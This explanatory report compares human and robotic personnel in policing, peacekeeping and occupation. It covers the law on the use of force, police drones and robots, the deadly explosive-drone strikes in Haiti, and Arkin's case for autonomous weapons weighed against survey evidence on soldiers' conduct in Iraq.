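# Human and robotic personnel in policing, peacekeeping and military occupation

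## What do police, peacekeepers and occupying troops do, and when may they use force?

Police officers, peacekeepers and occupying troops carry weapons, but they spend most of their time among people they are not supposed to fight. They patrol streets, run checkpoints, question witnesses, calm quarrels, arrest suspects and occasionally shoot people. Machines could in principle take over some of this work. A remotely operated robot is a ground machine or drone whose operator steers it from a distance and directs any force it uses. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human action. Whether such machines could do the work as well as people depends on what the work involves and on the law that governs it.

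### What each force is for

Police keep order, prevent and investigate crime, and bring suspects before the courts. Domestic law gives them their powers. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) apply to every officer who holds police powers, especially the powers to arrest and detain. They also cover soldiers in countries where the military does the policing. Physical force is a limited part of the job. According to the College of Policing's *Use of force, firearms and less lethal weapons* (2013), the official British guidance, officers settle many conflicts by choosing their words well.

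Peacekeepers are soldiers, police officers and civilians whom states and international organisations send to countries at war or emerging from one. The UN Security Council authorises the UN's larger missions, while regional bodies and alliances run others. Past UN missions supported the first democratic elections after the civil wars in Mozambique and Cambodia and disarmed thousands of child soldiers in Sierra Leone. According to Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in August 2026 that states increasingly deploy missions to contain violence, whereas earlier missions carried out peace agreements.

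Peace operations had 78,633 international personnel at the end of 2025, 49% fewer than at the end of 2016, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Defense News' *Peacekeeping troop numbers fall to lowest in at least 25 years* (2026). The institute attributed the latest cuts mainly to late or unpaid contributions to the UN. A shortage of troops gives missions a reason to consider machines, whatever their merits.

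An occupying army is, broadly, one that controls another state's territory without the inhabitants' invitation. Its duties follow from that control, whether or not any international body approved the invasion. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires the occupier to restore and ensure public order and safety. *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists this duty among the few provisions of the law of war that concern law enforcement. Soldiers who fought their way into a city may therefore have to guard its hospitals and arrest looters.

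An army in combat ordinarily uses force to defeat the enemy's armed forces. Police and peacekeepers try to keep a population safe, and use force as a last resort. If resistance continues during an occupation, the same soldiers may have to fight and police at the same time.

### Observation, contact and force

The tasks of police, peacekeepers and occupying troops fall into three groups. Observation means finding out what is happening, by patrolling or watching a place. Contact means dealing with people directly, from conversation and mediation to searches and arrests. An arrest often involves some physical compulsion, but it counts as contact because the officer has to deal with a particular person, who may cooperate. Force means using weapons, including less-lethal ones such as pepper spray and Tasers, which officers use to stop people without killing them, though they sometimes do kill.

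| Task | Police | Peacekeepers | Occupying troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: patrolling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observation: watching a line or a site | Sometimes, for instance at a border or a large event | Yes; in some missions this is the main task | Yes, for instance at checkpoints and depots |
| Contact: talking, calming, gathering information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact: mediating between armed groups | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
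| Contact: searching and arresting | Yes | Where the mandate allows, often in support of local police | Yes |
| Force: less-lethal weapons | Yes | Yes, mainly in crowd control | Yes |
| Force: firearms to protect life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Force: attacking enemy fighters because of their status | No | Only under exceptional mandates | Yes, where fighting continues |

In practice, the tasks in these rows overlap. A patrol that watches a market also talks to the stallholders, and seeing it may deter an attacker without anyone firing. This makes it hard to say how much of a patrol's value a camera drone could provide.

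The actions in the bottom rows are used much less often than those in the top rows. UN reviews have found that peacekeepers hardly ever use force to protect civilians (IPI Global Observatory, 2019). Much of their protective work consists of political dialogue, human rights monitoring, patrolling and observing lines of control. The rarity of force could mean that missions achieve a lot without shooting, or that peacekeepers are unwilling or unable to act when they should. *The Evolution of the Use of Force in Peacekeeping* (Dorn and Langille, 2023) gives some support to the second reading. Its review of UN operations found that misuse of force was seldom the problem, and that failure to use force caused the outrage. The rarity of force is therefore not evidence that a mission could do without the ability to use it.

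Observation is difficult because the area can be too large for patrols to cover. UN Peacekeeping calculated that its mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, when it had more than 17,000 troops, had one soldier for every 4,800 inhabitants and every 135 square kilometres.

### Two legal standards on force

Two sets of rules govern when these forces may injure or kill. Law-enforcement rules come mainly from human rights law, above all the right to life, and apply in peace and in war. Under these rules, officials may use force only in response to something a particular person is doing or threatening to do, and lethal force only as a last resort. Conduct-of-hostilities rules are part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. They allow soldiers to attack enemy fighters because of their status as fighters, without first showing that a particular fighter is dangerous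 at that moment.

*The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), an account of a meeting of 22 experts in Geneva, compares conduct-of-hostilities rules with law-enforcement rules. One case the experts considered was a fighter asleep and alone. Under conduct-of-hostilities rules, the use of force against him is presumed to be militarily necessary. Under law-enforcement rules, soldiers must capture rather than kill him unless he poses an imminent threat to life, which is rarely the case when someone is asleep.

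Both standards include a principle of proportionality, but the harms that count are different. A commander in combat must weigh the expected harm to civilians and their property against the military advantage of the attack, but does not have to count the life of a lawful target. A police officer must weigh the danger a person poses against the harm that force would do to both that person and bystanders. The duty of precaution differs in the same way. Soldiers must take constant care to spare civilians, whereas police must plan an operation to avoid, as far as possible, using force at all.

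The usual reference for law-enforcement rules is the Basic Principles, which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. The ICRC classes them as soft law, which, unlike a treaty, does not bind states by itself. Human rights bodies have nonetheless relied on them widely to judge whether officials used force arbitrarily. Principle 4 requires officials to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. Under Principle 5, when force is unavoidable, officials must use it with restraint and in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and their aim, keep injury to a minimum, and get medical help to anyone hurt as soon as they can.

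Principle 9 deals with firearms. An officer may use one against a person only for these purposes:

- to defend himself or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life;
- to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists;
- to stop such a person from escaping.

Even then, an officer may shoot only if less extreme means are insufficient. The principle sets a stricter test for shooting with intent to kill, which is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". An officer may not shoot a fleeing shoplifter. Nor may he shoot a known member of a violent gang just for belonging to it, although in war a person may be shot for belonging to an enemy army.

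Officers must also identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to heed it, unless doing so would put someone at undue risk or be clearly pointless (Principle 10). A public emergency does not justify departing from the rules (Principle 8). Other provisions cover crowds, prisoners, training, reports after a shooting, the liability of commanders and the protection of officers who refuse an unlawful order to use force.

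Principle 9 mentions only firearms. The ICRC holds that similar limits should apply to any other potentially lethal force. This matters for robots, which might carry an explosive charge or an electroshock device instead of a gun. The ICRC also warns against relying on how a weapon is labelled, because a plastic bullet can kill at close range and a riot-control agent can kill in a closed room.

In Britain, College of Policing guidance usually leaves the decision to fire to the individual firearms officer, who must judge how immediate the threat is and be able to justify the decision in court. A commander may authorise a shot only when he has decisive information that he cannot pass on to the officer, or in a hostage rescue when a shot is absolutely necessary to save life. The College rejects advance authorisation that takes effect automatically when events reach a set "tipping point", because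 officers might misread a complicated instruction and kill someone needlessly. British police chiefs have also rejected requiring officers to escalate force through a fixed series of steps. Gaggioli, by contrast, describes escalation of force as part of the human rights standard unless it appears impossible. Both positions require the least force that will work, but the British one leaves more to judgment at the time.

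Deciding which standard applies can be harder than applying it. Police in peacetime have only law-enforcement rules to consider. In a civil war, a man whom soldiers are hunting may be both an enemy fighter and a criminal under domestic law, and fighters may hide in a crowd of rioting civilians. Military and police work also overlap during occupation. *Use of force during occupation* (2012) treats this overlap as inevitable, using Iraq in 2003 and 2004 as its example. Experts disagree on where to draw the line between the two. Gaggioli reports that some armies use graduated warnings at checkpoints even though they doubt whether law-enforcement rules bind them in war. The 1990 text does not directly address how human rights law applies when a machine makes the decision.

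### How peacekeepers came to use more force

The United Nations sets three principles for its peacekeeping: the consent of the main parties to the conflict, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence and defence of the mandate. Consent gives a mission the freedom to move and work, though leaders who agree in the capital cannot guarantee that an armed group in the provinces will cooperate. The UN compares an impartial peacekeeper to a referee, who favours neither team but still penalises fouls.

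Peacekeepers were once more restricted in their use of force. The earliest missions, in places such as Palestine and Kashmir, sent unarmed observers. The UN first deployed an armed force in 1956, during the Suez crisis, and allowed it to shoot only in self-defence. In 1973 the UN also permitted force in defence of the mandate. Dorn and Langille find that Cold War missions seldom used the force they were allowed, apart from the operation in the Congo in the 1960s, which escalated into open combat.

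The disasters of the 1990s changed the debate about when peacekeepers may use force. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists killed more than 800,000 people, the Security Council cut its force there from 2,548 troops to 300, by Dorn and Langille's count. The remaining troops still saved more than 20,000 people at places they held or watched. A year later, Bosnian Serb forces pushed past a small Dutch battalion at Srebrenica, a UN "safe area", and murdered over 8,000 men and boys.

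In 1999 the Security Council gave its mission in Sierra Leone a mandate to protect civilians, at first as a minor part of the job. According to the International Peace Institute's *The Future of the Protection of Civilians* (2021), such mandates have since become the Council's most common and broadest way of authorising force. They typically let peacekeepers act to protect civilians under imminent threat of physical violence, so a soldier may now shoot to defend strangers as well as his own unit. In 2013 the Council went further in the Congo, creating a Force Intervention Brigade to carry out targeted offensive operations against armed groups.

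In 2026, five of the UN's 11 peacekeeping missions have an explicit mandate to protect civilians, according to *Protection of Civilians (PoC)* by ZIF, the German centre for peace operations. The one in Lebanon is due to close by the end of December. Peacekeepers can protect civilians without shooting. In August 2025, for example, the mission in South Sudan was sheltering around 37,000 people at a site within its base in Malakal.

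Force remains a last resort under these mandates, and even lawful force may be a mistake for the mission. The United Nations says that those who decide on force must consider the threat, public perceptions, the humanitarian effects and, above all, the effect on local and national consent.

### Degrees of human control

Machines differ in how much of the decision to use force they leave to people. Suppose a man with a knife has shut himself in a flat and the police have a tracked robot fitted with a Taser. Under remote operation, an officer in a van drives the robot up the stairs, aims through its camera and fires. With a human in the loop, the robot finds the man and aims by itself, but it cannot fire until an officer approves that shot.

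With a human on the loop, the robot can fire by itself if its software classifies the man's movement as an attack, while an officer watches the video and can stop it. The officer needs enough time to intervene, and cannot veto a shot that takes half a second. A fully autonomous robot would go in, select the man as a target and fire with nobody supervising. The conditions in its software would be much like the "tipping point" that the College of Policing rejects for human marksmen. However, the College was worried about people misunderstanding an instruction, whereas a machine is more likely to err by applying the instruction exactly in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

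These degrees describe a machine's independence in using force, which can differ from its independence in other functions. A drone that flies its own patrol route and sends back pictures moves autonomously, but it is not an autonomous weapon system. If an officer fitted it with a weapon that only he could aim and fire, the drone would still fly itself, but he would operate the weapon remotely.

The useful question is therefore which tasks, under which degree of control, need a person, and whether that person must be at the scene. Asking whether robots can replace the police is too broad to answer. Remote operation, for example, leaves decisions to a person but removes that person from the scene, so it avoids objections to machines that decide for themselves but remains fully open to objections about the loss of human presence.

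## Which police tasks have already been given to machines?

So far, police have mostly used machines to observe. About 6,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States now own drones, which they use to find missing people, examine fires and crashes, and support tactical teams. This estimate, reported in NPR's *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are hurting cash-strapped police departments*, comes from the Law Enforcement Drone Association, which trains and certifies police on drones and so has an interest in their spread. Armed machines are much rarer in police work, although they have killed more than a thousand people in Haiti.

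### Drones that answer emergency calls

A drone-as-first-responder programme sends a camera drone to an emergency call, usually before any officer arrives. Chula Vista in California started one of the first in 2018. Older systems need a pilot on a rooftop to keep the drone in sight, but newer ones do not. Spider's Web's *Policjant jeszcze jedzie, a dron już patrzy. To przyszłość interwencji* describes the version made by Skydio, a large American supplier. The drone sits fully charged in a docking station and can take off within about 20 seconds of a dispatcher selecting a call. Software helps to plan the route and avoid obstacles while an operator supervises from a command centre.

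One operator can oversee several police drones, according to TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US*. The flying is therefore becoming autonomous. People still choose which calls the drones answer, interpret the pictures and decide whether to send a patrol.

American aviation rules normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight, so a police force that wants to fly across a city needs a waiver. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), reported that hundreds of police departments had obtained one. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies held waivers, according to an EFF count cited by TechSpot. The Federal Aviation Administration sped up its approvals in April 2025 and issued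 more waivers over the next ten months than in the previous seven years. An agency that holds a waiver may not be running a drone programme.

The figures on speed come from sources with different interests. *Called 911?*, Fernández's article for The Independent, gives the police departments' numbers for Chula Vista and St. Louis. The Redmond and Brookhaven numbers come from the vendors, Skydio and its distributor Axon, which also makes the Taser. Axon announced in November 2026 that it would invest about $1.2 billion in Skydio, so it has a financial interest in the drones appearing effective.

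| Place | When the drone arrives | Calls closed without an officer | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, Maryland | Median of 4.6 minutes after the call | 19.5% of drone deployments | University researcher |
| Chula Vista, California | About 97 seconds, on average | About one in five | Police department |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Possibly within 70 seconds of dispatch | – | Police department |
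| Redmond, Washington | 1 minute 33 seconds, on average | – | Vendors |
| Brookhaven, Georgia | 53 seconds, on average | About 10% | Vendors |

These times are not directly comparable, because St. Louis measures from when a dispatcher assigns the call and Montgomery County measures from when the call comes in. Some claims have even weaker support. *Drone as a First Responder Programs Rapidly Transform Law Enforcement Response Nationwide*, a press release by the advocacy group DRONERESPONDERS, says drones let police turn back ground units on about 25% of responses. It attributes this figure only to unnamed source material, and a note in the release says another of its statistics is unverified.

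The best evidence on drones as first responders comes from a randomised controlled trial in Montgomery County, run by Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer. Such a trial uses chance to decide where a measure applies, which allows a fair comparison. According to the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*, police deployed drones 652 times between December 2025 and April 2026. Drones took a median of 4.6 minutes to arrive, compared with 12.3 for patrols. When police sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time.

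Part of this advantage comes from earlier launches, because Montgomery's pilots listen to emergency calls live and can send a drone before a dispatcher has processed the call. Almost half of the drones arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer. Response times also improved on calls without a drone, which suggests that the drones freed patrols for other work.

Mourtgos published results for Montgomery and Philadelphia in October 2026. Drones helped most with second-priority calls, such as a shop theft in progress, where they arrived about two minutes sooner than the typical response. This gain is much smaller than the gap between the Montgomery medians would suggest. Fernández adds that it was not possible to tell from the data whether faster arrival was worth the money and the loss of privacy.

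The share of calls closed without an officer can mislead. In Montgomery it counts cases in which the pilot judged that nobody needed to go, and a pilot can be wrong. It also depends on which calls get a drone. TechSpot cites an analysis of Chula Vista's programme that found frequent flights to calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. A camera can show that a noisy party has ended, but if the call is about someone in distress, whom a camera cannot calm, closing it without sending an officer may only mean that the police did less.

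Drones clearly help by showing officers what they are about to face. Police in Redmond received a report of three teenagers in balaclavas waving what looked like rifles. While officers were still on their way, they learned from a drone's camera that the guns were replicas. Such information could prevent a shooting, but the response-time trial did not measure whether drones reduce the use of force. Mourtgos is studying that separately.

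Police who use drones still need officers on the ground, even for observation. On the first day of the St. Louis programme, two drones checked places where a missing boy might have gone so that officers could search elsewhere, and an officer on foot found him.

Police drones also film everyone beneath them. According to Spider's Web, security researchers discovered in July 2026 that anyone with a certain public web address could watch video from five San Francisco police drones, including footage of arrests and uninvolved people. Montgomery County publishes its drones' flight paths and has promised not to use them for patrols or passive surveillance.

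### Robots in buildings

Ground robots do a narrower job. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), dated 4 February, covers three models. Digidog has four legs, weighs about 32 kilograms, climbs stairs and walks at up to 3.5 miles an hour. PackBot runs on tracks and has an arm that can lift about 20 kilograms. Avatar, the smallest, weighs about 11 kilograms and has a range of up to 300 metres. All three are remotely operated, and the operator must stay at the scene and keep continuous control.

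The policy permits the use of robots for search and rescue, for evidence searches in places officers cannot reach, and for incidents involving hostages, barricaded suspects, hazardous material or terrorism. When officers ask one of two specialist units for help, a supervisor in that unit decides whether a robot is appropriate. The robots carry microphones and loudspeakers, so an officer can talk to a man who has locked himself in a flat, as well as observe him, while staying out of his sight and reach.

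Officers may not use the robots for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control, or immobilising a vehicle or suspect. The department does not arm them or use facial recognition with them. It also keeps none of their video or sound, which protects the privacy of people inside a searched home but leaves no recording from the robot if they later complain. The department wrote these limits itself and can describe further uses in an addendum.

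Small drones now do similar work indoors. About three years ago, a man wanted for killing his former girlfriend shut himself in a house in Ocean County, New Jersey, with another woman, and fired 41 shots at police. An officer outside flew a camera drone through a broken window, and the video showed the man dead on the floor. Police then set off two stun grenades in the room, and the woman ran out and surrendered. The drone let officers check whether the gunman was alive without entering the room, but they still had to get the woman out themselves.

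### Dallas and Maine

In July 2016 police in Dallas, Texas, became the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot. According to Har and Lauer's Associated Press report, *Police can now legally use killer robots* (2022), a gunman named Micah Xavier Johnson opened fire on officers as a protest against police brutality was ending. He killed five and injured nine other people. After an hours-long standoff at El Centro College, police packed a bomb-disposal robot with explosives, sent it into an alcove of the college and detonated them, killing Johnson. A grand jury declined to charge the officers.

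In Dallas, police officials, not the robot, chose the target, the weapon and the moment. They used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver a bomb so that no officer had to enter Johnson's line of fire. But a bomb injures whoever is near it, whereas a marksman can stop after one shot and can usually see who is behind the target. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told the reporters that this is why police who need lethal force often have better options.

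Two operations in Maine show that the effects of an explosive charge are hard to predict. In June 2018, during a standoff in Dixmont, police used a robot to deliver an explosive meant to knock down one outside wall of a house, but the blast collapsed the roof. The man inside was shot twice after the explosion but survived, and the state later settled his lawsuit. In April 2020, Maine police blew a door off a house with a small charge, and when the suspect came out firing, officers shot and killed him. In both cases, police aimed the explosive at the building rather than the person inside.

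Few departments followed Dallas. Lomax said that after a brief alarm about killer robots, he heard little about the idea until 2022. That year, San Francisco's supervisors approved explosive robots for extreme situations, but the city soon reversed the decision. After a public backlash, Oakland's police dropped a plan to mount shotguns on robots but said they would fit pepper spray instead.

### Drones against school shooters

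In a newer American proposal, drones kept inside a school would use less-lethal force against a gunman before police arrive. The system, Campus Guardian Angel, is made by the Texas company Mithril Defense. According to Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?*, pilots in Austin, Texas, would find the attacker using the school's security cameras, the drones' own cameras and digital maps. They would then try to distract or stop him with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and ram him with the drones if that failed. Deltona High School in Florida has introduced the drones, and the Volusia Sheriff's Office has practised there with the company's pilots. EFF lists trial programmes in Florida and Georgia for autumn 2026.

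These drones are also remotely operated, but their pilots work for a private company, hundreds of miles from the school. The case for them is that a drone already in the building might reach a gunman before the first officer does and draw his fire away from pupils. Nobody has shown that this works. EFF points out that in the company's demonstrations, the drones crash into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. A real attacker might fire at a small moving drone and hit the people fleeing behind it.

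Some readers of Police1, a news site for police, worried about corridors full of panicking children and about pilots who did not know the building. One wanted artificial intelligence to fly the drones because it might react faster than a pilot in another state. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of what police want, but the same reasoning is likely to recur for weapons whose value depends on speed, because a remote pilot can seem to slow them down.

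### Explosive drones in Haiti

Haiti's police have gone much further. Since March 2025 the government has attacked armed gangs with small four-rotor drones carrying explosives. The gangs control large parts of the capital, Port-au-Prince, where police operations can turn into street battles.

A task force created by Haitian Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé runs the drone strikes. Its members are Haitian police officers and employees of a foreign private military company, according to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026). The company, Vectus Global, belongs to Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Vectus Global sent nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year contract, and that the task force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police.

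It is less clear who operates the drone in a given strike. Prince told American media in 2025 that he had assigned Salvadoran employees to help the police use armed drones, according to Newsbeast's *Δεκάδες άμαχοι νεκροί σε πλήγματα drones που χρησιμοποιούνται εναντίον συμμοριών στην Αϊτή*. In *Haiti* (2026), the most detailed public account, Human Rights Watch calls on the government to explain the chain of command and the contractors' part in it.

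There is no single official death toll. Human Rights Watch compiled data from several sources up to January 2026. The Miami Herald quotes an earlier total from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. The UN's office in Haiti, BINUH, counts casualties by quarter in its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) and *Haiti* (2026), and Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports BINUH's latest figures. The periods overlap, so the rows below cannot be added together.

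| Period | Counted by | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| March to mid-September 2025 | Türk | At least 559 killed, including 11 children |
| March 2025 to 21 January 2026 | Human Rights Watch | At least 1,243 killed, including at least 43 adults reportedly outside criminal groups and 17 children; 738 injured, at least 49 of them reportedly outside such groups |
| October to December 2025 | BINUH | 19 residents without gang ties killed and 13 injured, by drones and helicopter fire together |
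| April to June 2026 | BINUH | Nine people without gang ties killed or injured, including six children |
| July to September 2026 | BINUH, in Global Issues | At least four killed, including two children, and 10 injured, apparently people without gang ties |

According to Human Rights Watch, bystanders and children made up about 5% of the dead. BINUH's report for the end of 2025 allows a rough comparison with ground operations, in which 147 of the 789 people killed or injured, or about 19%, were residents without gang ties. Subtracting the ground figures from the totals for all operations leaves 590 people killed or injured from the air, of whom 32, or about 5%, were residents without gang ties.

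Bystanders may therefore have made up a smaller share of the people hit by drones than of those hit in street gunfights between police and gangs. But the comparison depends on who counts as a gang member, which is hard to establish after an explosion in a district that gangs control. BINUH acknowledges that it lacks the field staff to determine the exact age of the young people killed.

A low share of bystanders among the dead would not make the strikes lawful, since police may not kill people merely for belonging to a gang. Human Rights Watch examined seven videos of drones attacking people and vehicles. Some of the people carried weapons, but none appeared to be committing violence or threatening anyone's life at that moment. The organisation concluded that many strikes looked like deliberate extrajudicial killings, and Türk said most were probably unlawful. By the end of 2025, BINUH had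 no information that the authorities had opened investigations into deaths in these operations.

The strike of 20 September 2025 was among the worst for bystanders. A gang leader in the Simon Pelé district was preparing to give children presents for his birthday when a drone exploded near the recreation complex where the children had gathered. It killed ten people who did not belong to the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. The operators of such drones watch detailed live video, but this did not prevent the deaths. Human Rights Watch does not establish what the operators saw that day.

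The strikes have not secured the capital either. In a July report to the Security Council, the United Nations (2026) credited specialised police units with forcing gangs out of some strategic places, but called the gains partial and fragile. In the following months, gang members regained a foothold in Bel Air and La Saline, two neighbourhoods that security forces had cleared earlier in the year. The head of BINUH responded by calling for a stronger state presence in recovered areas. Drones that destroy themselves on impact cannot provide that presence. The strikes continue, and police drones reportedly hit the Martissant district on 13 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Port-au-Prince Hears Blasts, Drones Reported* (2026), which found no published death toll.

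### Who decided to use force

Most police drone flights are for observation. Chula Vista alone has flown more than 25,000 drone missions. In Haiti, Human Rights Watch counted 141 armed drone operations over almost eleven months, which killed more than 1,200 people. It knew of no other country where police had repeatedly used explosive quadcopters.

People directed the force in all of these cases. Police officials ordered the explosion in Dallas, operators in Haiti control the drones' flight and weapons, and pilots in Austin fly the school drones. None of these is a confirmed case of a police machine choosing by itself to use force on a person. Police have adopted autonomy for take-off and navigation, on drones that carry only cameras. Haiti's record is therefore evidence about remotely operated weapons and their operators, and it cannot show whether an autonomous weapon system would have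 chosen its targets better or worse.

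## Would robots show more restraint than people, and could they tell who is a threat?

Police officers and soldiers sometimes use force wrongly because they are frightened or angry, and sometimes because they mistake a harmless person for a dangerous one. Robots do not get frightened or angry, but they could still shoot a harmless person by mistake. Anyone arguing for robots therefore has to address whether they can tell who is a threat, as well as whether they would show more restraint.

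### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument that autonomous weapon systems could behave better than soldiers. He expects such machines to make mistakes, but he argues that soldiers break the laws of war often enough that even an imperfect machine could spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed.

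The most important part of his argument at a checkpoint is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching driver is a bomber may shoot because he could die if he waits. A robot can let the car come closer, and if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a machine. Commanders could therefore give robots stricter orders on when to fire. This works only if nobody else is within range of the bomb.

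Arkin adds that robots need not have the fear, anger and frustration that lead soldiers to commit crimes. They also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they expect and ignore whatever contradicts it. He thinks this may be partly why the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

He also argues that robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that can detect people through walls, and could combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could monitor their behavior and report abuses, and that soldiers who knew this might behave better.

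Much of what Arkin wrote about war also applies to policing. Police officers have reason to be afraid, since American public safety workers are injured at more than four times the average rate (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*). In Sweden, three officers shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun (Colledanchise, 2021, *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*). A robot could have waited to find out whether the gun was real.

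Arkin's laboratory also built prototype software meant to keep an armed robot within the law. He describes this "ethical governor" in a collection of papers from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). Before the robot may fire, the governor checks the proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if it violates any. Even if the attack is permitted, the robot may carry it out only if a human commander has obligated it to do so.

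The governor can only be as good as the robot's perception. If the vision software labels a toy as a rifle, the governor will apply correct rules to wrong information. Arkin acknowledged in 2010 that telling combatants from non-combatants was one of several "daunting problems" still to solve. In 2017 he thought ethical autonomy was probably still a decade or two away from use in battle.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

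Arkin's main recent evidence of human failings is a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team. The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, and held focus groups. It was the first time military leaders in Iraq had asked such a team to examine ethical conduct, according to the Army's announcement, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007).

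About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. In Arkin's list of the findings, 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Soldiers with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

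These disturbing figures do not represent American troops in general, let alone police officers. Officials quoted by HuffPost said they had chosen the units with the most combat. Many of the questions were also about attitudes, which people do not always act on. Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, credited good leadership with stopping troops from acting on bad thoughts (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). She also claimed that the troops who had such thoughts did not mistreat anyone, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment.

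Published accounts of the survey also differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Arkin reports that 45% did not agree that they would, which implies that 55% would. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the share who would as 44% of the same 1,320 soldiers. In both accounts, a large share of soldiers did not say they would report it.

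Warner and colleagues also studied whether training helped. In the winter of 2007–2008, soldiers in a brigade of about 3,500 attended a 60- to 90-minute session where their own leaders discussed clips from war films, including *Platoon*, and how they expected soldiers to treat civilians. The researchers surveyed a random sample of the brigade three to four months later and compared the answers with those of an earlier random sample.

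| Soldiers' answers | All soldiers surveyed, 2006 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

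The fall in hitting and kicking within the brigade could be due to chance, but the other changes are probably too large for that. The researchers could not assign the training at random, and soldiers who had recently learned the right answers may have become more willing to give them. Still, the results count against Arkin's view that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war in battle, even with training. The results also suggest that robots should be compared with well-trained, well-led soldiers, who may behave much better than the troops in the 2006 survey.

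One finding does support him. Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of mistreatment, and post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once the researchers had allowed for combat. Ambushes and the death of a friend do not affect a robot, and they affect a person operating it from somewhere safe less than they would affect someone at the scene, if at all.

### Which advantages need autonomy?

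Arkin argues for autonomous machines, but remotely operated ones already have several of the advantages he lists.

| Arkin's advantage | Does a remotely operated robot have it? | What autonomy could add |
|---|---|---|
| No need to protect itself | Yes, if the operator is out of danger | Little |
| No fear or anger | Partly; the operator may still be angry, or afraid for colleagues | Freedom from emotion, including mercy |
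| Better sensors | Yes | Nothing |
| No scenario fulfilment | No; the operator can misread the video | Possibly an improvement, though software makes errors of its own |
| Combining information quickly | Partly; a person still has to take it in | Speed |
| Recording and reporting abuses | Yes, if the owner keeps the recordings | Reports that do not depend on an operator |

The most important advantage for restraint, not having to protect oneself, comes from moving the person out of danger and does not require the machine to make the decision. If a robot can wait until a threat is clear, it can usually wait for an operator. Autonomy becomes useful when there is no time to wait, for example if a gunman is already shooting people, or when the radio link fails. In those cases the machine can no longer wait as long as Arkin hopes.

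Reporting abuses depends on the owner's policy more than on the technology. The New York police, for example, keep none of their robots' recordings.

Removing emotion also has a drawback, because emotion sometimes stops people from killing. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed about their fighting in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's data. Arkin treats this reluctance as an obstacle to getting people to fight, but some reluctance to shoot is desirable in a force that works among civilians.

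### Does distance make operators calmer or more careless?

Arkin himself warns that drone operators in Nevada who bomb people in Afghanistan and Iraq can become numb to it, because distance lets them pretend they are not killing human beings. He takes this idea from histories and psychological studies of war, which mostly concern older weapons.

Data on drone pilots' mental health do not suggest that they are indifferent to killing. Otto and Webber's *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013) found no significant difference in rates of mental health problems between US Air Force drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for factors such as age and previous deployments. However, a pilot can be distressed by killing and still be careless about whom he kills, so these data do not settle how careful drone pilots are.

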